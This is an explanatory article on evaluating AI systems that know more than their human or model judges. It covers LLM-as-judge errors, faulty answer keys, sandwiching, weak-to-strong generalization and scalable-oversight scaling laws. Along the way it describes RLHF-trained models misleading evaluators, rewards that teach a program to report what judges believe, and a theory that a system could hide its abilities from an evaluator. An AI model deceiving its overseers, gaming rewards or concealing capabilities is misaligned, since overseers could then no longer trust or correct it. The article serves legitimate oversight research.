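# Evaluating AI systems that understand a concept better than any available human judge

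## What it means for a system to understand more than its judges

Evaluating an AI system means finding out what it can do and how far to trust its answers. Usually, people write questions, record the correct answers and count how many of the system's answers match. This works as long as someone can supply the correct answers. It becomes unreliable when the system knows a subject better than the people or AI systems available to judge it, because a mismatch could mean that either the system or the judge is wrong.

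When a program looks for cancer in medical scans, the *judge* is whoever decides whether its answer is right, which could be a radiologist or another model. The *ground truth* is whether the patient has cancer, regardless of whether anyone knows. The *answer key* is the list of recorded diagnoses the evaluator uses to mark the program, and it can contain mistakes because people compiled it. The *capability gap* is how much better the program is than the judge at reading scans. The gap is always specific to a subject, so a program far ahead of its judge on scans may be well behind on treatment.

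Suppose that radiologists have found cancer in 10 of 100 scans, and that four more patients have tumours too faint for any radiologist to see. Measured against the radiologists' findings, a program that finds all 14 cancers scores 96%, while one that copies the radiologists scores 100%. Manheim, who raises this case in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, points out that the four patients would eventually develop tumours that doctors could diagnose, but he doubts that anybody would go back and compare those diagnoses with the program's answers. The problem is worse for treatment, because if a program prescribes a drug that every doctor considers a mistake, the doctors will refuse to give it and nobody will learn whether it would have worked.

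### Right answers, right reasons and grasp

A system can answer a question correctly without understanding the concept, whether by luck, from memory, or by relying on an accidental feature of the question that correlates with the correct option.

A system that gets the right answer for the right reasons bases it on the considerations that make it right, which is hard to establish even with a perfect answer key. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do scientific work, argues that whether an answer came from the data depends on what the system would have answered had the data been different, and no single run can show that. It proposes asking the same question over altered versions of the data. Suppose the question is which type of cell expresses a certain gene most strongly. One alteration leaves the best-supported answer unchanged, another removes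 so much that the data no longer support any answer, and a third makes the data support a different cell type. A system that uses the data should keep its answer in the first case, decline to answer in the second, and change its answer in the third, while one that recalls a textbook answer will name the same cell type every time.

The evaluator needs to know what the altered data support, which here requires only calculating an average. If the judge has not mastered the concept being tested, the judge may not know which alterations should change the answer, and so cannot rely on the test.

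*Grasp of a concept* is a stricter standard still. A system meets it when it can apply the concept correctly across the whole range of cases, including new ones. Reciting the definition is not enough. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. It treats a concept as a set of rules for classifying things, such as the rules that determine whether a poem is a haiku. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all texts relevant to the concept. An interpretation is a function $f$ that labels each text 1 if it is taken to fit the concept and 0 if not, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. A system fully understands the concept when its interpretation $f$ equals $f^*$ on all of $\mathcal{X}$.

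Nobody can check all of $\mathcal{X}$, so examiners check a few items and infer the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this inference is justified for people because they misunderstand concepts in few and regular ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the error. They define a keystone set as a minimal set of such questions for which any *human* interpretation that agrees with $f^*$ on the set agrees with it everywhere. This isn't guaranteed for a machine. If a model can misread a concept in ways that no person would, it can pass the whole keystone set and still have $f \neq f^*$, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding.

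They then tested for this in seven language models, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce or edit an example. It also got a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example wrong, while random guessing would get half wrong. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme.

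These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. Whatever the rates are, an exam written for people certifies understanding only in candidates who misunderstand things the way people do. The researchers could run this experiment because they, or the specialists they hired, knew $f^*$ for the concepts tested, such as the Shakespearean sonnet and the dominant strategy.

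### Four situations

How badly off a judge is depends on what the judge, and everybody else, can still do.

In the mildest case, the judge could not have produced the answer but recognises it when shown. Hardly anyone can find the two prime factors of a very large number, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them to check. A capability gap of any size does little harm in such cases. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists short mathematical answers, runnable code and logic puzzles as tasks where a fixed rule that takes little computation can often mark the answers. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also qualify if its author wrote it in a form that a program can check. Open-ended work usually has no single right answer and no rule for recognising one.

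Evaluation gets harder when the judge cannot recognise the right answer but an expert could. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe people without medical training who try to get sound medical advice from a language model that has learned from a great deal of both research and rubbish. They cannot tell which they are getting, but a clinician could, so the remedy, where there is money and time, is to find a judge with that expertise.

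Experts who cannot identify the right answer to a question can sometimes still rule out wrong ones. A difficult medical case may span several specialties, so that no single expert can diagnose it, but a heart specialist can still rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses judgments of this kind ("this option is wrong") to evaluate systems on questions that no available expert can answer.

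Other questions have a correct answer that no human can confirm. In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) ask how anyone could validate a whale-to-English translator with no bilingual to consult and no reference translation for comparison. If whale calls carry meaning, the translator is right or wrong regardless of what people think of its English. Some of these questions can be settled later. For example, a tumour that no radiologist can see on the day of the scan can be confirmed once it grows.

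People disagree about whether some questions, such as moral ones, have any facts beyond human agreement. Suppose a system condemns a practice that almost everyone, after long reflection, finds innocent. The system may understand morality better than its judges if moral truths are independent of what people think, but it is probably mistaken if moral standards come from human reflection. To grade the answer, a judge first has to take a side in that dispute or find a method that doesn't depend on settling it.

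These situations depend on the question, the judge and the date. They are not categories of system, since the same language model could encounter all of them in one afternoon.

### When people can no longer set the exam

Whole tests can fail as well as single verdicts. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, look at benchmarks, the standard sets of questions by which developers compare models. The established routine is to collect questions, attach an answer key and grade. Marro and colleagues give the name "post-comprehension regime" to the situation in which this routine no longer measures any significant improvement among the strongest models. In that regime one or more of four conditions hold:

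1. People cannot reliably write questions at the frontier of what the models can do.
2. Ground truth is unavailable. Even if a model proposes a reference answer, people cannot in practice verify it.
3. People cannot assess an answer as a whole.
4. Labels of difficulty lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

The words "one or more" matter because one condition can hold without the others. Marro and colleagues report that the language model Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the problems of a 2025 mathematics competition as soon as they came out. A test like that becomes too easy to distinguish between the best models, even though its answer key may be sound. By contrast, a reader may be unable to verify all of a fifty-page proof but still be able to tell whether one disputed step follows from the step before. Marro and colleagues base their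 evaluation method on narrow checks like this, and they leave open whether it could extend to contested subjects such as ethics.

Difficulty labels fail in a way that is harder to detect. When every model misses a question, the question is probably hard if its author could solve it. If the author couldn't, it may be hard or it may be nonsense, and the scores don't distinguish the two.

Marro and colleagues hold that the field is now entering this regime. That seems fair for writing mathematics questions, but it would be too strong as a claim about every subject, because plenty of useful work still has answers that somebody can check. Software tools extend what people can check, but Marro and colleagues observe that people still have to understand what a tool does and whether they have given it the right problem.

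### Why chess and Go are the easy case

Machines have been stronger than people at chess for about two decades. Nobody seriously disputes this, and human judgement of the moves played very little part in establishing it.

Manheim imagines an evaluator in 1970 who asks grandmasters to grade a chess program's moves. This method would have worked for decades but begun to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the moves that won. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, and within ten years a program on an ordinary computer had beaten his successor, Vladimir Kramnik. In Go, the same change came in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, by four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move that most professionals would not have considered,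 and halfway through the commentators could not tell who was ahead, but AlphaGo went on to win by resignation.

The rules decide the winner, and a beginner can apply them. That takes the mildest of the four situations and adds an opponent, which removes the ceiling that an exam has: a perfect score on a fixed test leaves no room for improvement to show, but a stronger program can always beat a weaker one more often. Ratings turn those results into a scale. Under the Elo system, which chess uses, a player rated $R_A$ can expect to score

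$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

per game against a player rated $R_B$, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 points therefore means about 91% of the points. Grandmasters who lose every game cannot easily tell a program slightly above them from one far above them, as Manheim notes. Matches between programs can.

Competition ranks players but doesn't reveal the ground truth about any position. In chess, complete tables of perfect play exist only for positions with up to seven pieces, and nobody knows for certain whether perfect play from the opening position ends in a win or a draw. A program can also win consistently without understanding every kind of position. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examines KataGo, a Go program that is far stronger than any human but misjudges groups of stones that form a closed loop. Amateurs easily learn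 to handle these shapes. Even after KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, a newly trained attacker won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024 that searched deeply before each move. The weakness had gone unnoticed through years of ordinary wins until an opponent was trained to look for flaws.

Most subjects, unlike games, have no rules that decide a winner. When two programs disagree about a diagnosis, the disagreement doesn't show which one is right. A doctor could choose between them, but the result would then depend on the doctor's judgment, which brings back the capability gap. Measurable outcomes help in some fields, though they may show that a system is better than people without showing by how much. Manheim gives the example of a self-driving car that has fewer accidents than human drivers. As long as it keeps to the speed limit, nobody learns whether it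 would still be safer at much higher speeds.

Research on what to do in these other subjects is called *scalable oversight*. Bowman and colleagues define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. It remains mostly a research programme. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

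*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, to measure the capability gap between an overseer and a stronger AI system. It treats oversight as a game between the two, and considers chains in which each model, once vetted, helps to oversee the next. For a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, the estimated chance that oversight succeeds is 51.7% in a debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game of hidden roles), 10.0% when the task concerns code with hidden backdoors and 9.4% in a wargame. These rates differ widely even though the gap in general ability is the same in every game, and they fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

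## How judges fail when the system knows more than they do

A judge can accept a wrong answer that looks right (a false positive) or reject a right answer that looks wrong (a false negative). False positives are the more obvious danger because they let through bad medical advice and broken code. But a system that knows a subject well gives few wrong answers, so a judge who knows less may produce far more false negatives than false positives.

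Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right, and the judge misjudges one answer in ten, whether the answer is right or wrong. The judge rejects 95 right answers and accepts 5 wrong ones. The system scores 86% instead of 95%, and about two thirds of the answers the judge marks as mistakes are correct. If the system were right only half the time, the same judge would make 50 errors of each kind, and the score would be correct. An evaluator who had tested this judge on mediocre systems would have found nothing wrong with the scores.

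Judges make most of their mistakes on questions they couldn't have answered themselves, and those are the questions where a more knowledgeable system has something to add.

### Machine judges

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers, because this is cheap and the grades correlate well with people's preferences about style. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this method still works when correctness matters more than style. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench, and had six language models answer all 200, which gave 1,200 responses. Three human annotators marked each response as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the researchers dropped the 14% that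 got no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one task, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and had to choose the correct one. The researchers measured agreement with the human experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce. They knew which questions each judge had answered correctly when it took the test itself, so they could separate the two groups. GPT-4o's results were:

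| | No reference answer | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

When GPT-4o used its own answers as the reference, its agreement with the experts fell from 0.86 on questions it could answer to 0.16 on questions it couldn't. It did better on the latter with no reference, presumably because its own wrong answer led it to favor responses that repeated the mistake. When given the right answer, GPT-4o compared these responses almost as well as the others (last column), so they weren't simply hard to compare.

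A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, against GPT-4o's 68%, but with expert references it judged the same responses better than GPT-4o did without them. It matters most that a reference is correct, whoever wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average agreement with the experts was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had verified them, and 0.69 with the experts' own answers. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that verifying a model's answers is a workable substitute for writing references from scratch. Verification saves a lot of labour, but it still requires someone who can tell whether an answer is right.

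All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would answer many more of the questions. A better judge is reliable on more questions, but the systems it grades have improved too, and the same difficulty arises wherever they know more than the judge.

Judges without a trusted reference tend to be too lenient. Krumdick and colleagues found that models accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own, especially when the judge had no reference or used one it had written itself. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes an experiment in which 14 models checked each other's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Most of them almost always agreed with the feedback, whether or not it was right, and a high rating in general use did not predict skill at checking. In an earlier test, described in *LLM-as-a-Judge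 & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) had people insert false information into answers, and the judges failed to mark the answers down.

References can instead lead a judge to reject right answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 624 answers that judges had marked right or wrong against reference answers. The judges wrongly accepted only 5 but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A mismatch with the reference was therefore much weaker evidence that an answer was wrong than a match was that it was right. Judges who were also given independently retrieved facts scored right answers that the references had missed much higher.

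Incomplete references mislead judges most when many answers would be acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference answer raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) from 0.645 to 0.919 in a task where only the reference answer was acceptable. Part of that gain was mechanical, since a right answer repeated the reference. But when the task was to find errors in summaries, a reference summary led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors. This evidence is weaker, because the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. A plausible explanation is that a good summary can include a true sentence that another good summary leaves out.

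A wrong reference is worse than an incomplete one. When Krumdick and colleagues altered the experts' answers to reach a false conclusion in the same style, the judges rejected many correct responses. References taken at random from other questions did not have this effect, apparently because the judges could see they were irrelevant. Occasionally a judge noticed that the altered reference was wrong and overruled it, but an evaluator could not rely on this.

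### Human judges

Human judges have difficulties of their own, including lack of time. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), although later work has cast serious doubt on part of it. Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training a model to give answers that people rate highly, also makes the model's wrong answers harder to catch.

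Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which. The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward learned from people's judgements of the reading task and once with a reward learned from general chatbot preferences.

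| Task and source of the reward | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of this task | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

After training, the models hardly got better at either task, yet evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first reading condition, evaluators became less accurate than chance. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the change didn't come from reduced effort. Wen and colleagues attribute it to the outputs. The trained reading model produced more convincing false evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers,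 while the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code behind this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and argue that these may account for much of the result. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge in the forum version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that this evidence is not comprehensive, since they did not redo everything.

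So the experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF makes people worse judges, though it doesn't show the opposite either. The bugs that Chandna and colleagues describe concern the training, so they cast less doubt on the error rates measured before it. Those rates were already high, with people accepting more than 40% of the wrong answers when given three minutes and a long passage.

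More time doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because people also defer to a system they expect to be right. In the first of two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They recorded a first answer, questioned the language model GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again, taking about seven minutes per question in all. They knew the model was usually right but not always. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

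On their own, people got 55% right. With the model's help they got 69%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers. Another group first read arguments that a model had written for both options. They moved less towards the model's answer and finished at 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. When the model was wrong, they did better than the first group, but that comparison was exploratory. The planned tests showed no overall gain in accuracy.

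People did sometimes catch the model's mistakes. Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them still finished with the right answer. The researchers read those 72 conversations and found that in 20, the model had switched to supporting the right answer along the way, so there was little to catch. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by combining its replies, or did both.

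In the second experiment, people could research a model's long answers online. They became more confident in the answers after doing so, even when the answers were wrong. Structured guidance from the model on how to check its claims gave no overall advantage.

*Confirmation bias* also offers an explanation of earlier, more hopeful results, though with less direct support. Bowman and colleagues had found that people who talked to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses their data and reports that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. It suggests that participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. That policy would beat either party alone even if participants couldn't spot the model's errors. Its advantage would shrink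 as models came to know whatever the people know, though this prediction is an extrapolation. The explanation is plausible, but people probably also ask more follow-up questions when a question is hard, which would produce the same link between longer conversations and wrong answers.

To answer a question, someone who would be right 55% of the time on their own should usually defer to a model that is right 75% of the time. But deference is useless for evaluating the model, because a judge who always defers will give every system a perfect score.

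### Wrong answer keys

An answer key lets a judge grade without relying on their own knowledge, but the key can contain errors. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4-generated reference answers that came with their 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

Answer keys written by human experts also contain errors, particularly on the hardest tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026 it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for science, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test that specialists wrote to be at the limit of expert knowledge. FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the recorded answers to those questions conflict with published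 research.

Part of the reason may be how people build such tests. Humanity's Last Exam was meant to contain questions that leading models could not yet answer, so it screened out the ones that models got right. This filter also raises the share of questions whose recorded answers are wrong. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions and record a wrong answer to 50 of them. A model that knows the right answer to 90% of the other 950 eliminates 855, which leaves 95 sound questions. If the model never gives the same wrong answers as the experts, all 50 faulty questions stay in, and they make up more than a third of the final 145. With a model that can answer 99% of the sound questions, only nine or ten of those would survive, and most of the test's recorded answers would be wrong.

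A faulty key limits the score of a system that is right. If a fraction $e$ of the recorded answers are wrong, a system that gets every question right scores

$$1 - e.$$

If every error in the old FrontierMath had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect system would have scored 58%, because 42% of the problems had errors. Some errors may have been in the wording of a problem instead, so the real ceiling was probably higher. On the audited part of Humanity's Last Exam, the ceiling would be about 71%.

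Errors in an answer key can also rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on 30 of them. System A answers all 100 correctly and scores 70. System B answers 63 of the 70 correctly keyed questions correctly. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 18 times and makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key 12 times. B therefore scores 63 + 12 = 75, five points more than A, although it answered only 81 questions correctly.

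B scores higher because the 12 errors it shares with the key outnumber the 7 it makes on sound questions. This could plausibly happen in practice, since a model that learned from the same textbooks as the question writers may well share their misconceptions, and one that has seen the answer key will match it everywhere. A very high score can therefore be a bad sign. In this example, any system that scores above 70 must have given at least one wrong answer.

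### When the judgement becomes the training signal

Developers also use judgements to train systems, and then the judge's mistakes change what the system does as well as distorting measurements of it. In reinforcement learning, the system produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that earned high rewards. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. $R^*$ is what developers want, such as a correct answer. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the rating that a person gives in the time available. $R^{\text{train}}$ is an automatic imitation of that rating, which developers use because asking a person to rate every answer would cost too much. Training increases $R^{\text{train}}$, but it improves $R^*$ only to the extent that the two agree.

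Random mistakes by the judge do little harm. If the judge gets one verdict in five wrong regardless of the answer, a right answer earns the reward 80% of the time and a wrong one 20%, so the system still does better by answering correctly. The harm comes from mistakes that favour a particular wrong answer.

Consider again the program that reads medical scans, and the tumours that are too faint for radiologists to see. Suppose that the radiologists accept the verdict "clear" on such a scan 95% of the time and the verdict "cancer" 10% of the time. If the program answers "cancer" with probability $p$, its expected reward is

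$$0.10\,p + 0.95\,(1-p) = 0.95 - 0.85\,p,$$

which is highest at $p = 0$. Training will therefore teach the program to call these scans clear, even if it can detect the tumours perfectly well. Its measured accuracy will go up while it does so.

The reward favours the right answer only if the judge accepts it more often than any wrong answer the system could give. This condition becomes harder to meet as the system improves, because a more capable system can produce more wrong answers, including more persuasive ones. In the limiting case, a system that predicts what the judge would believe and reports that earns the maximum reward. Training on a faulty answer key has the same effect, because it rewards the system for reproducing the key's mistakes.

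The programming task in Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how this could happen. In a trial run, their evaluators had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers trained the model by rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. Before training, its faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, even though the model had never seen them. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Given the bugs that Chandna and colleagues report, the experiment is best taken as an illustration of the mechanism and is poor evidence of how often normal training produces it. The calculation about the scans doesn't depend on the experiment, but it does depend on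 the judges having a systematic bias, which will be more common in some subjects than in others.

### What an evaluator cannot tell apart

The radiologists in this example cannot tell a faint tumour from healthy tissue, so looking at thousands more scans would not make the program's score a better measure of its accuracy. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) develops a general theory from this observation.

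Let $\Sigma$ be the set of everything that someone might show to an evaluator $A$, and let $P_A(s)$ be what $A$ perceives when shown the item $s$. Two items are equivalent for $A$, written $s \equiv_A s'$, when $P_A(s) = P_A(s')$. This divides $\Sigma$ into groups such that $A$ can tell items in different groups apart but cannot tell apart items in the same group. Mathematicians call such a division a partition. Any verdict $f$ that $A$ reaches has to come from what $A$ perceives, so there is some rule $g$ with $f(s) = g(P_A(s))$. It follows immediately that

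$$s \equiv_A s' \;\Rightarrow\; f(s) = f(s').$$

An evaluator must give the same verdict on two things that look identical to it, which limits the tests it can grade. Mahran describes a test as a set of cases together with a rule $G$ that gives the acceptable replies $G(s)$ to each case $s$. Evaluator $A$ can grade the test only if $G(s) = G(s')$ whenever $s$ and $s'$ look identical to it, written $s \equiv_A s'$. Scans break this condition when one with a faint tumour looks the same as a healthy one, because the acceptable reply is "cancer" for the first and "clear" for the second. Radiologists who rely only on what they see have to apply one standard to both, so they will wrongly accept or reject some reply whichever standard they choose.

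Mahran then compares the distinctions the evaluator draws with those the system draws. If the evaluator can tell two items apart and the system cannot, the system has to respond to both in the same way, and an evaluator who tries both can notice. If the system draws all the evaluator's distinctions and some more besides, it can respond as though it drew only the evaluator's, and its replies will not reveal the others. Under the theory's assumptions, then, passing a test can show only that the system distinguishes at least as much as its evaluator. Establishing more than that requires an evaluator who can draw finer distinctions, and asking more questions or prompting more skilfully cannot substitute for one. The result also doesn't show whether the evaluator's distinctions were fine enough for the job, because a pass looks the same either way.

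The theory is about the ability to tell things apart, which is necessary for competence but far from sufficient. A program that copies its input back distinguishes every input but may understand none of them. Mahran also assumes that a system's reply depends only on the current input, and he leaves aside whether a real model could infer how its evaluator perceives things. These simplifications matter much more for his claim that a system could hide its abilities perfectly than for the limit on verdicts, which holds for any judge whose verdict depends only on what that judge perceives.

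This limit applies to a particular evaluator, and people can change the evaluator. A radiologist with a biopsy result can distinguish two scans that look identical. Similarly, with an expert's reference answer, GPT-4o could judge responses to questions it couldn't answer itself. Several evaluators can also distinguish more together than any one of them can alone, if each notices something the others miss. Adding more language models may not achieve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three language models judging medical answers repeated another judge's errors about twice as often as independent judges would have.

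## Testing an evaluation method where the answer is known

An evaluation method can't be checked directly on questions nobody can answer, but an evaluator can test it on questions with known answers. The evaluator chooses a judge who doesn't know the answers, hides the answer key, and has the judge reach verdicts using the method. The evaluator then scores the method by comparing the verdicts with the key. For example, a hospital could ask first-year medical students to use the method to judge the scan-reading program's reports on old scans with known biopsy results. If the students' verdicts match the biopsies, the method has worked across at least one capability gap.

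That gap comes from a difference in training. Researchers can also create a gap by giving competent people too little time, or by hiding a document that the system can see. The type of gap matters because a quoted passage may be all that a judge without the document needs to recognise the right answer, but it may not help a judge who lacks the skill. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that experiments with debating models often withhold the decisive evidence from the judge, and that the gains from debate were smaller in an earlier study that paired weak judges with stronger models.

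### Sandwiching

The best-known test of this kind is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her example was GPT-3, a language model that could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit but by default wrote like a random internet user. Researchers take such a model and choose two groups of people, one that knows less than the model and one that knows more. The first group tries to get reliable work out of the model, and the second group then grades the result. With a translation model, the first group might barely know French and the second might be fluent in both languages.

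The experts must not take part until the end of the experiment. Otherwise, it would show how well novices do with expert help, which they won't have when the system knows more than every expert. In the discussion below her post, Cotra endorsed a commenter's strict version of this rule, under which no data from the experts may enter the training process.

Bowman and colleagues describe the work as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it performs well, and the experts then compare it with a model trained under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and start again. The goal is a method that non-experts can get right on the first attempt, because in the real case no expert will be available to tell them they failed.

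Their first experiment, in 2022, was simpler. People answered multiple-choice questions by chatting with a language model. The researchers didn't retrain the model, and they used existing answer keys in place of experts. One task used exam questions, many on specialised subjects. The other used questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit. Each task had 100 questions per condition and five participants, of whom the researchers kept four.

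| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants developed sensible habits, such as asking for individual facts before asking about the question as a whole, restarting the conversation to see whether the model would repeat itself, and requesting quotations they could look up in the story. They were much worse at judging which answers to trust, which a judge without an answer key also needs to do. On 84 of the exam questions, the four participants' combined confidence was at its maximum of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

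The experiment was easier than the real case in several ways, most of which Bowman and colleagues acknowledge. Participants learned the right answer after each question, so they could see which of their habits worked. The researchers dropped two people, one from each task, who had scored 84% and 89% without help, because they knew too much to serve as novices. That was reasonable, but it also removed people the model might have failed to help.

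Later human studies are less encouraging about plain conversation with a model. In the larger experiment from *Confirmation bias*, people helped by a model scored lower than they would have by copying its answers. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A good method could still exist, since this is an average over many tasks, but the finding makes Bowman and colleagues' result look unusual.

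A judge who already knew the answer can make a useless method look good, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before and after they saw a debate. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and the difference can be attributed to the debate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), paid participants rated the accuracy of sentences written by AI, some of them with the help of an AI fact-checker. Comparing ratings made with and without a tool measures how much it improves people's supervision.

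*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends sandwiching to tasks without a fixed answer. Non-experts ask a model to build software that they couldn't write or check themselves, and success is measured by how close they come to what an expert supervisor achieves. Grading the finished program would be costly and wouldn't separate misunderstandings of what the user wants from ordinary programming errors. Another complication is that the experts know more about software, but only the user knows what the user wants. A commenter on Cotra's post had compared this to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract, and said people have faced the problem for centuries without finding a good solution.

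### Weak-to-strong generalization

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human judge with a small language model, which let them test many tasks and vary the gap in ability between the judge and the model it supervised. They trained the small model, the weak teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples, then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. To find out what the student could have achieved, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers and called its score the strong ceiling.

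They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score. The same fraction can describe Bowman and colleagues' experiment, with unaided people as the teacher and the estimates for experts as the ceiling. Individual participants using the model recovered 0.55 of the gap on exam questions and 0.63 on timed reading.

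The measure becomes unstable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. A one-point error in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.25 when it is 4 points.

On yes-or-no questions, the student in this example must disagree with its teacher at least 12% of the time, so it could score at most 88% against the teacher's labels. A student that copied every mistake would score 100%. Scoring both against the hidden answer key shows that the first student is better.

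A large model trained on partly wrong labels can become more accurate than the labels. Burns and colleagues explain this by proposing that the model has already learned most of what it needs from the text it was first trained on. The labels only have to indicate which skill to use, not teach it, and labels that are mostly right may be enough for that.

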